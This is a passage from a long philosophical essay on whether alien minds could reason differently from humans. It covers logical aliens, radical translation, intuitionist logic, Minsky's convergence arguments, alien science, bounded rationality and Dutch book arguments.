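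Conant argues that we cannot even conclude that logical aliens are impossible. To rule something out, we have to understand what we are ruling out, and the argument was that there is nothing here to understand. If the words "a being that thinks illogically" express no thought, then "there cannot be a being that thinks illogically" expresses none either. The possibility we seemed to consider and reject was an illusion. Conant finds this method in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which tells readers to throw away its own sentences like a ladder they have climbed. Strandberg (2021), in a review of *The Logical Alien*, sums up the result by saying that the question whether there could be a logical alien should get neither a yes nor a no.

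*The Logical Alien* (2020), edited by Sofia Miguens, reprints Conant's paper with eight replies and his long answers to them. Much of the dispute is historical. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, criticises Conant's understanding of Frege on the necessity of logic. A. W. Moore argues that Descartes's remarks about contradictions were aberrations, not his official view. Charles Travis, in *Where Words Fail*, argues that the young Wittgenstein was wrong to admire Frege's idea that language prevents us from saying certain things about concepts, and wrong to reject his view of logic as a science. Barry Stroud doubts whether necessary truths can be explained at all.

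In a review of the volume, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, Nicola Spinelli raises an objection that bears more directly on aliens, asking why a thought about something impossible should not be a thought. Conant's argument assumes that grasping a thought means grasping what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. Spinelli counters with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense, such as "but or home", and absurdity, such as "round square". Nobody can picture a round square, but people can wonder whether any exist and explain why none do.

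Mathematics seems to support Spinelli. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, we can suppose that the list of primes ends, multiply all the primes on it together and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so the result must have a prime factor that is missing from the list, which contradicts the supposition. Readers can follow this proof even though the list of primes could not end. In the same way, we can use our logic to work out what would follow if an alien broke one particular logical law. Conant's argument is more convincing about an alien that shares none of our logic, because that description gives us nothing to reason from.

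### The wood-sellers

Wittgenstein later gave a more concrete example. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he imagines people who stack timber in piles of varying heights and price each pile by the area of ground it covers. They even justify this by saying that anyone who buys more timber must pay more.

Suppose wood sellers charge by the area a pile covers, at 5 coins per square metre. A hundred square beams, each a metre long and ten centimetres thick, cover one square metre when stacked ten high, so they cost 5 coins. Spread out in a single layer, the same beams cover ten square metres and cost 50. A visitor might spread out a pile in front of the sellers, hoping to show them their mistake. Wittgenstein has them reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. He suggests we would presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have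 a different system of payment.

Stroud examined the example in *Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity* (1965) and asked what else these people would have to believe. Do they think that a plank grows when it falls from its edge onto its side, or that they themselves shrink when they stand on one leg? Someone might pick up as much wood as they could lift, drop it, and find that they had lifted more than they could lift. The more we try to answer such questions, the less we understand the wood-sellers. They seemed intelligible at first only because Wittgenstein told us so little about them. Stroud concluded that people might have calculated differently, since it is a contingent fact that we find our own ways of going on natural. But it does not follow that we can understand what the alternative would be like.

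The wood-sellers may also just be charging for the area the wood covers, as garden centres do with turf, or using "more" to mean "more spread out". If so, they are unusual traders who reason as we do. *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?* (2023) similarly argues that logical aliens in general are either straightforward and unproblematic or something we cannot recognise as logical.

Real cases may be harder to sort. In *Penser comme un Autre*, Rosanna Wannberg (2021) complains that *The Logical Alien* never tests its ideas against real cases. Psychiatrists and patients' relatives have to deal with delusional speech, some of which seems to be pure nonsense and some reasoning from mad premises. Wannberg doubts that a purely logical approach can help them understand the patients or show that they never will.

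### Translating "and" and "not"

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine approaches the matter through translation. He imagines a linguist who must learn a language without a dictionary or interpreter, only by noticing which sentences its speakers accept and reject. To find a word for "not", the linguist looks for an expression that turns a sentence they accept into one they reject, and vice versa. A word for "and" joins two sentences into one that speakers accept only when they accept both parts.

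Suppose that the linguist guesses that *zu* means "not", and then finds speakers who accept both "wet" and "*zu* wet" on the same afternoon. Quine would say that the linguist has mistranslated *zu*, which may mean something like "slightly", rather than that the speakers believe a contradiction. We already interpret each other this way when someone asked whether it is raining answers "it is and it isn't", and we assume that it is drizzling. For this reason, Quine was suspicious of reports that some human societies had a "prelogical" mentality. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he applied the point to unorthodox logicians. He thought that when they tried to deny a basic law, they only changed the subject.

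His student Donald Davidson extended the argument from logical words to beliefs in general. An interpreter begins by knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and each is evidence for the other. Davidson's example is a companion who sees a ketch sail by and admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts but differ in where the rear one stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. If their eyesight is good and the boat is close, we choose the second explanation. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, we can interpret a speaker only if we take most of their beliefs to be true and consistent. He concluded that we could never have good grounds for saying that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

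Many philosophers have objected that this limits what we can recognise, not what can exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and their language could not express it. If one of them argued that there could be no truths beyond their concepts, he would be wrong. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we cannot.

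Nagel's example is persuasive about concepts but less so about logic, because physicists who understand relativity still try not to contradict themselves. But minds may exist whose activity we could never interpret as accepting or rejecting anything. Quine and Davidson give us a reason not to say that such minds follow a different logic, since we would have no evidence for it, but they don't give us a reason to think that no such minds exist. If astronomers recognise only signals that they can interpret, they will find only minds that share much of our logic, and may mistake signals from any others for natural noise.

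### A reasoner without excluded middle

Some people already reason by a logic different from the usual one. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, do not accept *excluded middle*, the law that for every statement A, either A or not-A is true. They hold that proving "A or B" requires proving A or proving B. Proving excluded middle would then require a proof or a refutation of every statement, which nobody can supply.

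The difference shows up in two proofs that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational result. (A rational number can be written as a fraction of whole numbers.) Both proofs use the known fact that √2 is irrational.

The first proof considers the number √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, the theorem holds, because √2 is irrational and here is an irrational power of it that is rational. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2:

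(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

That number is rational, so the theorem holds in this case too. Most mathematicians accept this proof. An intuitionist rejects it because its first step relies on the law of excluded middle and it doesn't show which pair of numbers satisfies the theorem.

The second proof raises √2 to the power log₂9, the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give 9. Since √2 is 2^(1/2), the result is 9^(1/2), or 3. It remains to show that log₂9 is irrational. If it were a fraction m/n, with m and n positive whole numbers, then 2^m would equal 9^n. But 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. The intuitionist accepts this proof because it names both numbers. It argues by contradiction only to show that log₂9 is not a fraction, and intuitionists prove negative statements that way.

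Intuitionists accept that excluded middle is never false. Suppose that "A or not-A" were false for some A. Then A could not be true, because that would make "A or not-A" true. But then not-A would be true, which also makes "A or not-A" true. This contradicts the supposition, so "A or not-A" is never false. The intuitionist accepts every step of this argument and declines only to move from "not false" to "true". Spinelli mentions that in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "or", a statement has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has an intuitionist one. He adds that nobody in either camp seriously believes that the other isn't thinking logically.

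Alien intuitionists would have no special trouble with a list of primes. Anyone can settle whether a given whole number is prime by trying a finite number of divisors, so even an intuitionist agrees that every whole number either is prime or is not.

The logician Graham Priest goes further. He holds that some statements, such as "this sentence is false", are both true and false, and he favours a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. But he does not think that *every* statement is both true and false. Conant recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam once proposed that it could never be rational to give up the truth that not every statement is both true and false.

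Maksudova-Eliseeva cites rival logics against Frege, whose argument assumed there is only one logic. These rival logics show that an alien need not share ours in every detail. But people invented them and argue about them in a common language, so their users are not the beings Frege imagined.

### The Tortoise's demand

Two minds could also accept all the same logical truths and still differ in what they infer. Lewis Carroll made the point in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue about a proof in geometry. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

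- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says it does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, so he writes C down as another premise. The Tortoise then asks why it should accept Z on the basis of A, B and C. That would require (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D as well, and the list of premises keeps growing.

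Adding premises will never help, because the Tortoise has yet to infer anything from the ones it has. Accepting a rule of inference means being ready to move from premises to a conclusion. Frege respected this distinction. Conant points out that Frege stated his rules of inference in ordinary prose rather than in his logical notation, because the notation depended on them.

The same limit applies to any attempt to teach logic by radio. A sender can transmit axioms and state that certain conclusions follow from them, but the receiver must already be able to make some inferences. A filing cabinet can contain A, B and C without ever producing Z. The Tortoise contradicts nothing we say, so it is not a logical alien in Frege's sense. Still, if it never drew a conclusion from any "if" statement, a translator who followed Quine would begin to doubt that its "if" meant what ours does.

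### Concepts with no counterpart

Two species could share every rule of logic and still be unable to state each other's premises. Matti Eklund explores an extreme version of this in *Alien Structure* (2024). According to Nikhil Mahant's (2025) review, the book opens with an explorer who reports a scientifically advanced community whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. Its speakers find it incredible that reality could contain what would make our sentences true. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, since it would be a miracle if every possible language were familiar to us.

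An alien language, in Eklund's sense, differs from ours in how its sentences represent the world. "Socrates is wise" picks out an object and gives it a property, whereas an alien sentence might do nothing of the kind. Exotic grammar alone does not make a language alien. Eklund considers a "flat" language whose words are all of one type, so that a sentence might read "αβγ". We could perhaps translate this as "α, β and γ stand in a certain relation", in which case only the grammar is unfamiliar. Eklund believes that we could *describe* an alien language in English but not *present* reality as it does.

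Kevin Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we can borrow terms we lack. If we hear angels use the word "flurg", we can introduce a word F and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this reply and objected that F would not represent its referent in the same *way* as "flurg". Similarly, we could let the letter A mean that Socrates is wise, but the letter would not display an object with a property. Richardson answers that it could if we stipulated that the crossbar stands for Socrates, the rest of the letter for wisdom, and their being joined for his being wise. Likewise, we could stipulate that F has whatever logical form "flurg" has. Richardson grants that this may be impossible in practice, but sees no reason why it should be impossible in principle.

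Richardson thinks we would lack *direct* understanding of an alien language, which means grasping what an utterance means as soon as we hear it. We could still know *that* the utterance has a certain meaning. On this account, a language is alien if understanding it directly requires cognitive resources that human languages do not use, or uses familiar ones in a fundamentally different way. The difference therefore lies in the speakers' cognitive architecture.

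Borrowed words would not help us much with inference. If we know that all flurgs are glim and that this is a flurg, we can deduce that it is glim without knowing what either word means, but only because "flurg" and "glim" behave like an English noun and adjective. If we do not know how the parts of an alien sentence fit together, we cannot tell what follows from it. Mahant adds that we can perceive words but not their contents. Aliens might utter perfect English sentences and mean something with an entirely different structure, and we might have to study their conventions and cognitive capacities to find this out.

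### Why induction is different

The arguments about disagreement and translation support a limited conclusion about deduction. If we can interpret what a being says, it must treat some claims as ruling out others, and it must usually give up a claim when it notices that two conflict. It may still reject the law of excluded middle, miss consequences that are obvious to us, or take no interest in proofs. These requirements should hold whatever planet the being comes from. Travis (2023), in *Logic's Rule*, explores the Fregean idea that nothing specific to a topic could ground a logical law, and facts about a planet are specific to a topic.

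Induction lacks this protection. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that denying a matter of fact never implies a contradiction. Someone who expects the sun not to rise tomorrow is almost certainly wrong but has not contradicted themselves. So Frege's question about beings who contradict our laws of logic does not arise for someone who merely generalises differently.

Logic alone cannot settle the disagreement between the two receivers of the prime-number message. Both can agree that the next number is 13 if the sender is listing primes and 15 if the sender is listing partition numbers. They can check each other's proofs and find no mistakes. They disagree about which sequence the sender is listing, and either assumption is consistent with the laws of deduction.

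Under the principle of charity, we would doubt a translation that had a speaker expecting dropped stones to rise and fires to freeze things, because it would attribute too many false beliefs to the speaker. We should therefore expect any alien we can interpret to share many of our everyday expectations about its surroundings. But charity requires agreement only on most things, so an alien could agree with us about stones, fires and thousands of other ordinary matters and still conclude that the lights on Earth's night side are fungi.

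## Whether shared constraints lead minds to the same ideas

Logic allows two species to generalise in quite different ways, but every thinking creature has limited time, space and materials. If these limits push minds towards the same few ideas, aliens could come to think much as we do without sharing an ancestor, a planet or a culture with us. Minsky makes the fullest case for this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He predicts that people and aliens will be able to converse, as long as the aliens want to cooperate, "because we'll both think similar ways". He also calls his arguments "very weak" and asks the reader to pretend, for brevity, that matters are clearer than they are.

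### Things, causes and goals

Minsky's first argument, which he calls economics, starts from the premise that a mind's power depends on how it manages its resources. A creature needs the concept of a thing to manage space and the materials that fill it, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. It also has to look for causes to learn which actions will help. Minsky thinks these concepts evolve easily and have no easy substitutes.

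Suppose a creature can notice 50 features of its surroundings, each either present or absent. That allows 2⁵⁰ scenes, or about a quadrillion. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice, so it could learn almost nothing from experience. If it divides the features among five objects with ten features each, it has only 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 possibilities to learn about, and what it learns about a stone in one scene will still be useful in the next.

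Replying to an imagined critic, Minsky argues that aliens would be worse off perceiving scenes as wholes than dividing them into things, as we do. He says enthusiasts for "seeing everything at once" ignore its drawbacks. A memory that worked like a hologram would find a match only when two entire scenes were almost identical. Dividing a scene into parts also lets a mind apply all its machinery to each part in turn. People do the same with thoughts when they put one clause inside another, and Minsky doubts that a creature unable to treat its own thoughts as things could have general intelligence.

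Minsky is less certain about how aliens would solve problems. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed a theory of problem-solving, the General Problem Solver, in which a mind makes progress by replacing a hard problem with easier ones. Minsky finds it hard to imagine intelligence evolving without this idea but sees no way to prove that every intelligence must use it.

The economics argument gives a good reason to expect that aliens divide up the world somehow, but it is less informative about how they divide it. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to sort 50 features into five groups of ten. Most would be useless because they would group half a stone with half a cloud, which don't move together as the two halves of a stone do. But several might be useful. An animal that hunts by smell could treat a drifting plume of scent as one thing and have no particular interest in the edges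 of the animal that produced it.

### A search through the simplest machines

Minsky's second argument, which he calls *sparseness*, is that simple useful ideas have no close alternatives, so different minds searching for ideas will find the same ones. When simple processes produce two similar things, he writes, "those things will tend to be identical".

A small set of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are few small sets of rules. For example, there are only 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, so rules written in ten digits can generate at most 1,024 different systems, however large each system is. If you change a single detail of one of these systems, probably no other short set of rules will produce the altered version.

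Minsky once tried to explore all possible processes by listing Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The number of possible tables grows very fast with the number of internal states. Under one common way of writing them, two-symbol machines have 20,736 possible tables with two states and nearly 17 million with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines on their own list.

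Some of the machines stopped. Many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols, one symbol at a time.

Two rules are enough to do this:

- If the square holds a 1, move right.
- If the square is blank, write a 1 and move right.

A machine that starts at the beginning of 111 runs to the end and turns the string into 1111, then 11111, and so on forever. Minsky calls machines that count this way A-machines and regards them as the seeds of arithmetic. A B-machine, which counts in a similar but not identical way, would be much more complicated. He concludes that a brain would be unlikely to imagine one before it had found many A-machines.

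The result is suggestive, but lengthening a string produces only the counting numbers, not addition or multiplication, and so not the concept of a prime. Minsky also had to decide which machines were interesting. A machine that repeats six steps behaves like a clock with six hours, and a species whose life depended on tides might have found it more interesting than a machine that writes an endless row of marks.

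The choice of Turing machines may also matter, because a tape of separate squares makes it easy to lengthen strings. Elementary cellular automata, another family of simple processes, use a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Some of these rules make a black line grow steadily longer, much as an A-machine does. But one produces triangles nested inside triangles, and another produces a pattern that looks random. A mind that searched this family first would still find something like counting, but it would also find other interesting things to think about.

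### Trying to change arithmetic

As a schoolboy, Minsky learned that a minus times a minus is a plus, and wondered whether numbers could have three signs instead of two. He spent days making up multiplication tables. Every attempt led either to wrong arithmetic, such as 1 equaling 2, or to something with no signs at all. He concluded that a three-signed arithmetic does not exist.

This is a little too strong. The Eisenstein integers are a consistent number system built from three units, 1, ω and ω², where ω × ω² = 1 and 1 + ω + ω² = 0. Because ω + ω² equals −1, the system contains the ordinary whole numbers, positive and negative, unchanged. The boy could have had a third sign, but his system would have contained ordinary arithmetic rather than been an alternative to it. This supports Minsky's larger claim that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or far more complicated.

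He invites the reader to leave out a number, say 4. Then 2 + 2 must be something else. If it is 5, then 5 is an even number, and so are 7 and 9. After making all the necessary changes, the reader will find that the numbers have new names but the same properties.

Making two numbers equal does more damage. If 139 = 145, then subtracting 139 from both sides gives 0 = 6. It follows that

4 + 5 = 9 = 6 + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3

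so the sum of two numbers can be smaller than either of them. Minsky allows that mathematicians have uses for such systems but calls them useless for keeping track of real things. A shepherd who counted this way could not tell nine sheep from three. People do use a similar arithmetic for things that come round again, as when they work out that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, but they still need ordinary numbers to count the days.

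Arithmetic is Minsky's best example, but he doesn't claim that every idea is like it. He expects aliens to share a few others, such as utility (a measure of how much someone values something) and linear approximation (treating a short piece of a curve as straight), and these might be enough to arrange some trade. He also warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us because complicated parts of the brain handle it without our noticing, and some aliens might find it astonishing. Sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways.

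Minsky also admits that his arguments may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. If aliens have gone far beyond us, their concerns may be unintelligible to us. He hopes that even they would still have some way to track the space and time they use.

Even where sparseness holds, it would not settle a disagreement like the one between the two receivers of the prime-number message.

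### From one physics to many sciences

Many people extend the argument from arithmetic to physics. In a Big Think interview, the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel said he had taken it for granted that any aliens capable of interstellar communication would know at least the laws of physics we know now.

The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson thinks this treats two claims as one. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, he accepts Newton's claim that the same laws apply on Earth and in the heavens. For example, nineteenth-century scientists worked out the second law of thermodynamics from engines and flasks of gas, and it also holds for black holes that merge more than a billion light years away. But the astronomer Carl Sagan and many physicists also argued that because our laws hold everywhere, everyone must discover them. The string theorist Thomas van Riet has no doubt that aliens will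 discover even string theory. Whiteson asks what could justify such confidence, given that human science is the only example we have.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already argued that we should expect other sciences to differ from ours, because what inquirers discover depends on their bodies, senses and culture as well as on nature. Intelligent creatures in an ocean under thick ice, for example, might understand currents and pressure very well but have no astronomy, because they had never seen a star. Rescher thinks that intelligent beings face many obstacles to developing science, and that we can no more grasp the science of remote aliens now than we can grasp our own science of the remote future.

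Size and temperature could matter as much as senses. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston, 2025) reviews a book by Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner and describes some of their examples. Very small aliens might experience quantum effects in daily life, while aliens somewhere extremely cold, where everything moves slowly, might perceive physics completely differently.

Instruments weaken this argument, because people study radio waves despite having no sense organ for them. The computer scientist Michael Arbib argued that Newton's laws are a reasonable first approximation almost anywhere, so any scientist should eventually recognise a description of moving particles, whether they perceive motion by sight, touch or X-rays. The philosopher Norman Swartz (2001) quotes Arbib's argument in *Beyond Experience* but rejects it, replying that there are many ways to set out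 the same physics and that we might not recognise an alien version.

Mass is a good example. We usually treat it as a basic quantity, measured in kilograms, but nineteenth-century astronomers could define a body's mass by the pull it exerts:

mass = acceleration × distance²

Objects at the Earth's surface, about 6.4 million metres from its centre, fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. By this definition, the Earth's mass is about 4 × 10¹⁴ cubic metres per second squared. The number and units differ from the usual 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, but they give the same orbit for the Moon.

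Swartz also cites the two versions of quantum mechanics that physicists produced in the 1920s. Schrödinger's used waves and Heisenberg's used matrices, which are tables of numbers. Swartz suggests that if one civilisation had only the mathematics of waves and another had only matrices, neither would understand the other's messages or even recognise them as mathematical. This may be true of their first exchange of messages. But Schrödinger soon showed that the two theories were equivalent, so the example also shows physicists reaching the same predictions from very different starting points.

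Swartz says that aliens are about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. He notes that people took thousands of years to invent a symbol for zero, and that two thousand years separated Euclid's geometry from the first alternatives to it. If such ideas were obvious, people should have found them sooner. This is a good argument against a fixed timetable for discoveries, but the comparison with Beethoven overlooks that a theory of orbits has to predict where the planets will be, while a composer can write any number of good sonatas without any such test. Swartz admits that neither side can prove its case from the history of science.

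Kukla (2008), in *The One World, One Science Argument*, accepts for the sake of argument that all intelligent beings share the same mathematics and laws of physics. Sagan had used this assumption to argue that we could learn to converse with aliens despite the differences between our planets and cultures. Kukla replies that shared science would not give us a common topic, because a single science contains vastly more truths than any species will ever consider, and two species may have considered different ones. Kukla examines several ways to choose a topic, including fundamental laws, mathematics, radio technology and conditions common to both planets, and concludes that the problem remains intractable.

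Suppose that one science is a library of a million books, from which two readers each choose a hundred at random. The chance that they choose any of the same books is only about one in a hundred. Minsky's sparseness would improve those odds by putting a few simple books near the entrance, where every reader is likely to pick them up. Kukla's objection is therefore weaker for counting than for, say, the chemistry of rocks. But it is stronger for mathematics as a whole than it first appears, since people who share the whole numbers can spend centuries on different questions about them.

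### Technology without explanations

Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, argue that aliens might be able to cross space without understanding physics, contrary to a common reply from defenders of a shared physics. The Egyptians built the pyramids without modern physics. Blacksmiths made excellent swords by trying different techniques over many generations, and people all over the world made bread, beer and cheese before anyone had seen a microbe.

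Whiteson and Warner concede that understanding helps. Doctors who knew nothing of germs went straight from handling corpses to delivering babies, and many mothers died. A species that understands physical laws is therefore more likely to develop advanced technology, but they don't think it strictly has to. They think what matters is whether aliens share our desire to explain things. Even the swordsmiths and bakers had explanations, though wrong ones.

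Trial and error looks much less practical for starships than for swords. A smith can throw away a bad blade and start again the same day. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, so a hundred failed attempts, one after another, would take more than four thousand years. Very patient aliens could still do it, and others might make most of their mistakes closer to home. But the longer each trial takes and the more resources it uses, the more a species gains from being able to predict the result.

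Predicting results does not require our explanations, however. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that aliens may understand time and causality differently, and that physics may be a collection of useful frameworks instead of one true description. Human physicists already use frameworks that seem to explain the same event differently. For example, they can work out how light bends on entering water by following the wave forward and calculating how it slows at the surface. They can also compare the possible routes between the two end points and pick the quickest. Both methods give the same angle, but only the first looks like a chain of causes. An alien that always used the second might predict everything we can about light without having the habit of looking for causes, which Minsky considers almost unavoidable.

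### What evolution repeats

Evolution on Earth offers some evidence about how often separate lineages evolve the same solution. Mammals and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, an example of *convergent evolution*. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many other examples and argues from them that something like human intelligence is a likely result of evolution. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that complex life can arise only by natural selection, so the same pressures should operate on every inhabited planet. He expects many of alien animals' solutions to be familiar, because they too would have to move, communicate and deal with competitors.

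Other biologists have stressed *contingency*, the dependence of evolution on events that could easily have gone differently. In the 1960s George Gaylord Simpson argued that the long series of events that produced humans was very unlikely to happen again. Ernst Mayr pointed out that eyes have evolved independently at least forty times, but human-level intelligence only once. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) argues that advances in biology make it unlikely that complex life is rare in our galaxy. Even if that is right, Mayr's point stands, because Earth has had abundant complex life but only one species that does physics.

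Minsky reads the same history more hopefully. He thinks that because we were the first species on Earth to develop a large intelligence, we probably did it in some likely way. But one success doesn't show whether such successes are common, because any species able to ask will find at least one example, itself, whether it took the usual route or an extraordinary one.

Convergence is also better evidence for shared abilities than for shared ways of producing them. Swartz objects that convergence is relatively rare and that people argue by analogy from similar organs to similar thoughts. Conway Morris's long list of cases casts doubt on the first objection, but the second is reasonable. All the known cases began with Earth's cells and genes, and even they do not match in every detail. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them,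 which creates a blind spot. In an octopus eye, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Both eyes evolved to do the same job, but their parts connect differently. If the same is true of minds, aliens might well judge distances and recognise predators as accurately as animals here do, but by different inference processes. Experiments on animal inference can test this more directly than comparisons of eyes can.

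### Limited minds and their shortcuts

Minsky argues that scarce resources make minds alike. But scarcity also forces every mind to take shortcuts, and minds may take different ones. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calls the condition of having limited time and mental capacity the "finitary predicament". In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), he argues that it would affect even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy and all the time until the universe runs down.

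You can check whether beliefs are consistent with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The beliefs are consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. Two independent statements need four lines, ten need 1,024, and *n* need 2ⁿ. Cherniak later imagined a machine that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. The table for 138 independent statements has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the machine would need more than 60 billion years, over four times the present age of the universe. A machine a trillion times faster could check only about 40 more statements in the same time, because each extra statement doubles the number of lines.

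Computers solve many much larger problems of this kind with better methods than truth tables. But no known method is fast in every case, and the good methods have different weaknesses. Some programs rule out possibilities systematically and can prove that no consistent combination exists. Others start with a guess and keep changing one value at a time. These often find a consistent combination very quickly, but they can't prove that none exists.

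Cherniak therefore rejects the idea that a creature must be perfectly logical to have beliefs. It must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to it. Someone who believed that the dam would break if it rained, and that it was raining, and who could never conclude that the dam would break, would be unable to act on those beliefs. But many people spent their lives wanting to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from axioms they accepted. Nobody denied that they accepted the axioms because they couldn't work this out. A creature that tried to draw every useful conclusion would be irrational, because it would neglect more urgent things. This gives a translator who follows Quine or Davidson a reason to tolerate many contradictions in an alien's beliefs.

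A creature's memory partly determines which inferences it makes. People easily combine two beliefs they have in mind at the same time, but they may hold contradictory beliefs for years if they use them in different situations. Cherniak finds it easy to imagine believers with other kinds of memory. They might notice different contradictions than we do.

In another 1981 paper, Cherniak went further and argued that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that no particular inference is required. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, points out the strange consequence that, on this view, a creature might be good at advanced logic but unable to infer A from "A and B". Evnine argues that any creature able to grasp theories must have a concept of "and" that obeys the usual rules, and gives similar arguments for "or", "if" and "not". Evnine acknowledges that these arguments depend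 on assumptions about what rationality requires. They make the strangest cases hard to believe, but still allow minds to differ in which of the harder inferences they find easy.

Herbert Simon called reasoning within such limits *bounded rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that Simon wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have, and the environments they live in. On this view, two creatures can reason differently and both be rational, because their limits or surroundings differ.

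Two creatures with the same abilities may do best to stop thinking at different points. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) discusses how a reasoner can weigh the benefits of further computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. The best choice also depends on how harmful delay is. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, and a creature can use either a method that takes one second and is right 90 per cent of the time or one that takes a minute and is right 99 per cent of the time. If each second of delay loses a point, the quick method is worth 90 − 1 = 89 points on average and the slow one 99 − 60 = 39. If each second loses a tenth of a point, the slow method is better, at 99 − 6 = 93 points to 89.9. Two animals with identical brains could therefore have good reason to use them differently if one has many predators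 and the other has none.

Differences in memory can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two species have visited the same eight planets, all with lights on their night sides. On four of them, with average temperatures of 5, 10, 15 and 50 degrees, somebody had built the lights. On the other four, at 40, 60, 65 and 75 degrees, the lights were natural. Both species then see lights on a ninth planet, which averages 48 degrees. The first species has an enormous memory and looks for the most similar planet it has visited. That planet is at 50 degrees, so the species concludes that somebody built the lights. The second has a small memory and keeps only the average for each group, which is 20 degrees for built lights and 60 for natural ones. Since 48 is closer to 60, it concludes that the lights are natural. Both species applied their methods correctly, and each method suits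 the memory of the species using it.

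## Mathematical results on when different reasoners come to agree

The two species that disagreed about the ninth planet did not use probabilities. Mathematicians have proved many results about when two reasoners will come to agree, but nearly all of them concern reasoners whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revise them by Bayes' rule. These results are relevant to aliens only if there is some reason for aliens to think in roughly that way.

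### Why an alien might use probabilities

The best-known reason is the *Dutch book argument*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an alien has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that the lights on Earth are artificial, and also a credence of 0.6 that they are not. A bookmaker offers it one ticket that pays 1 if the lights are artificial and another that pays 1 if they aren't. The alien thinks 0.60 is a fair price for each, so it pays 1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the alien loses 0.20 either way. If both its credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from it for 0.80 and collect 1.

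The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* states the general result that credences avoid a Dutch book if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

The Dutch book argument needs premises about betting as well as mathematics. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out two. The first is that someone with credence *p* in a claim ought to pay *p* for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true. The second is that someone who ought to pay certain prices for two separate bets ought to pay the sum for both together. An alien might reject the second premise. Offered tickets on a claim and on its negation together, it might notice that the pair is worth exactly 1 and refuse to pay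 more, just as a person who would pay 10 for an umbrella need not pay 20 for two. Even a species that never trades would spend time and energy acting on its guesses, and a creature that prepared too heavily both for a flood and for no flood would waste some of each. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* takes a similarly moderate view, that the argument deserves more attention than most critics give it but need not compel everyone.

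Even if the argument succeeds, it permits very different credences. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 protect a reasoner from a sure loss as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. Nor does it constrain how a reasoner learns. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that a reasoner could respond to news in any way it liked, and bets made at a single time would not expose it to a sure loss as long as its new credences also obeyed the laws of probability.

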